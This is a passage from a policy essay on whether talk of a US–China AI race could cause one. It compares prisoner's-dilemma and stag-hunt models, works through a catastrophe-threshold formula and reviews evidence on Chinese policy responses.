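In the formula, the lead is the gap between the first and second teams, so holding China back does not affect the leader's safety if the closest rival is American.

The model leaves out agreements between the teams, and it assumes that a team can always gain speed by giving up safety. In the unpublished paper *AI races*, Ord argues that companies are unlikely to end up at very low levels of safety because they would all prefer other arrangements, such as choosing at random who drops out or agreeing to publish their safety research.

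### When talk could cause a race

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) is a RAND report partly funded by Open Philanthropy. It models whether countries will race in the first place, whereas Armstrong and colleagues model how much safety teams will sacrifice in a race. Two countries simultaneously choose between a normal pace and a faster one that neglects risk, and exactly one of them will develop AGI. If being first is worth more than the perceived risks of hurrying, both are likely to hurry, although both would be better off if they slowed down together. If the risks look greater than the advantage, the countries may still hurry, but cooperation becomes more stable.

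In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other side does. If AI were like that, talk of a race couldn't cause one, because both governments would race even if neither had heard the story. For the talk to cause a race, AI would have to be a different game, a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back if it trusts the other to do the same, but prefers to race if it doesn't.

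Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence presents this kind of trust problem. They say that anyone who wants to race because superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage should also expect the race to increase the risks of war, losing control of the AI and damage to democracy at home.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, works out where one game turns into the other. Suppose the rival has stopped. A country that builds superintelligence alone gains a prize worth *W* if it can control the system and suffers a catastrophe that costs *D* if it can't. With *p* as the probability of catastrophe, building is worthwhile only if:

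(1 − *p*) × *W* > *p* × *D*, or *p* < *W* / (*W* + *D*)

The threshold is 10% if the catastrophe is nine times as bad as the prize is good, and 50% if it is only equally bad. The formula leaves out the harm of losing the race because the rival has stopped. Fear of a Chinese victory is therefore no reason to break an agreement that China is keeping, though it is a good reason to demand proof that China is keeping it.

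Above the threshold, each government's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In an example with invented numbers, finishing first is worth 1, finishing second is worth −1, and a catastrophe is worth −9 to each country. The chance of catastrophe is 20% whether one country builds or both do. If China holds back, the United States can expect −1 from building and 0 from holding back. If China builds, and the two countries would be equally likely to finish first, the United States can expect −1.8 from building too and −2.6 from holding back. The United States should hold back as long as it thinks China is less than about 56% likely to build.

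A story that raised Washington's or Beijing's estimate from 40% to 70% would change that government's decision. But if both governments put the chance of catastrophe at only 5%, they would race whatever they had heard about each other. Leaders who take the danger seriously and don't trust the other side are the most able to stop a race by changing the story. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND paper, also finds that risks that build up over time could make cooperation possible.

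### Whether China has changed course

Rendall and colleagues describe three dangers in a real race. The United States could lose it. The race could also lead to a nuclear war, for example if governments gave AI some control over launch decisions, or if each side expected to win because it hadn't noticed that the other had hacked its systems. Finally, people could lose control of superintelligence, since racing would leave less time for safety research and make collaboration on it harder. They warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American story takes hold, but they don't claim that this has happened.

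For the story of a race to cause one, Chinese leaders would first have to conclude that the United States was trying to use AI to dominate them, or that it was right about how much AGI matters. Either conclusion would give Chinese officials and scientists who wanted money for AGI a stronger argument against those who wanted caution. Eventually the leadership would have to move chips, researchers and money into a race.

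There is a little evidence that American talk of a race weakens advocates of AI safety in China. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which begins by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. One Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. That is only one person's remark, and Xi gave safety more prominence a year later.

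American talk of a race hasn't ruled out cooperation either. In spring 2026, after Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for joint work on AI, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting another country set the global standard. In September, Bessent proposed a channel for reporting AI incidents, and Trump and Xi then agreed to it.

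Evidence for the last step, in which Beijing moves its resources, is still missing. The looser rules of July 2023 and Xi's remark about the high ground both came before Aschenbrenner and Amodei published their essays. The rules are also easy to explain as help for a new industry. Chinese officials have reportedly told the country's AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States, but a government worried about leaks or arrests would do that even if it weren't racing to AGI. The events that clearly alarmed or excited Beijing were releases of powerful models, such as DeepSeek's R1 and Claude Mythos Preview, and neither led to a known crash programme.

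Chinese reactions to the controls are easier to find than reactions to talk of a race. In July 2023 China's ambassador to the UN accused "a certain developed country" of seeking technological hegemony and obstructing other countries' progress. Jin and colleagues describe how Chinese developers responded to chip limits by making more efficient models. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* warns of a "snowball effect", in which tighter American controls lead a cornered China to look for leverage, possibly over Taiwan. If Beijing pays more attention to American actions than to American rhetoric, softening the rhetoric would achieve little while the controls stayed in place.

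Neither government handled the H200 as the race story predicts. Trump allowed sales to China while he kept talking about winning, and Beijing limited the imports.

Washington could also try to reduce hostility without selling any chips. Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing research on how to keep AI under control, much as the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Even a government that wanted to win the race would have reason to share this research, because a rival that lost control of superintelligence would endanger everyone.
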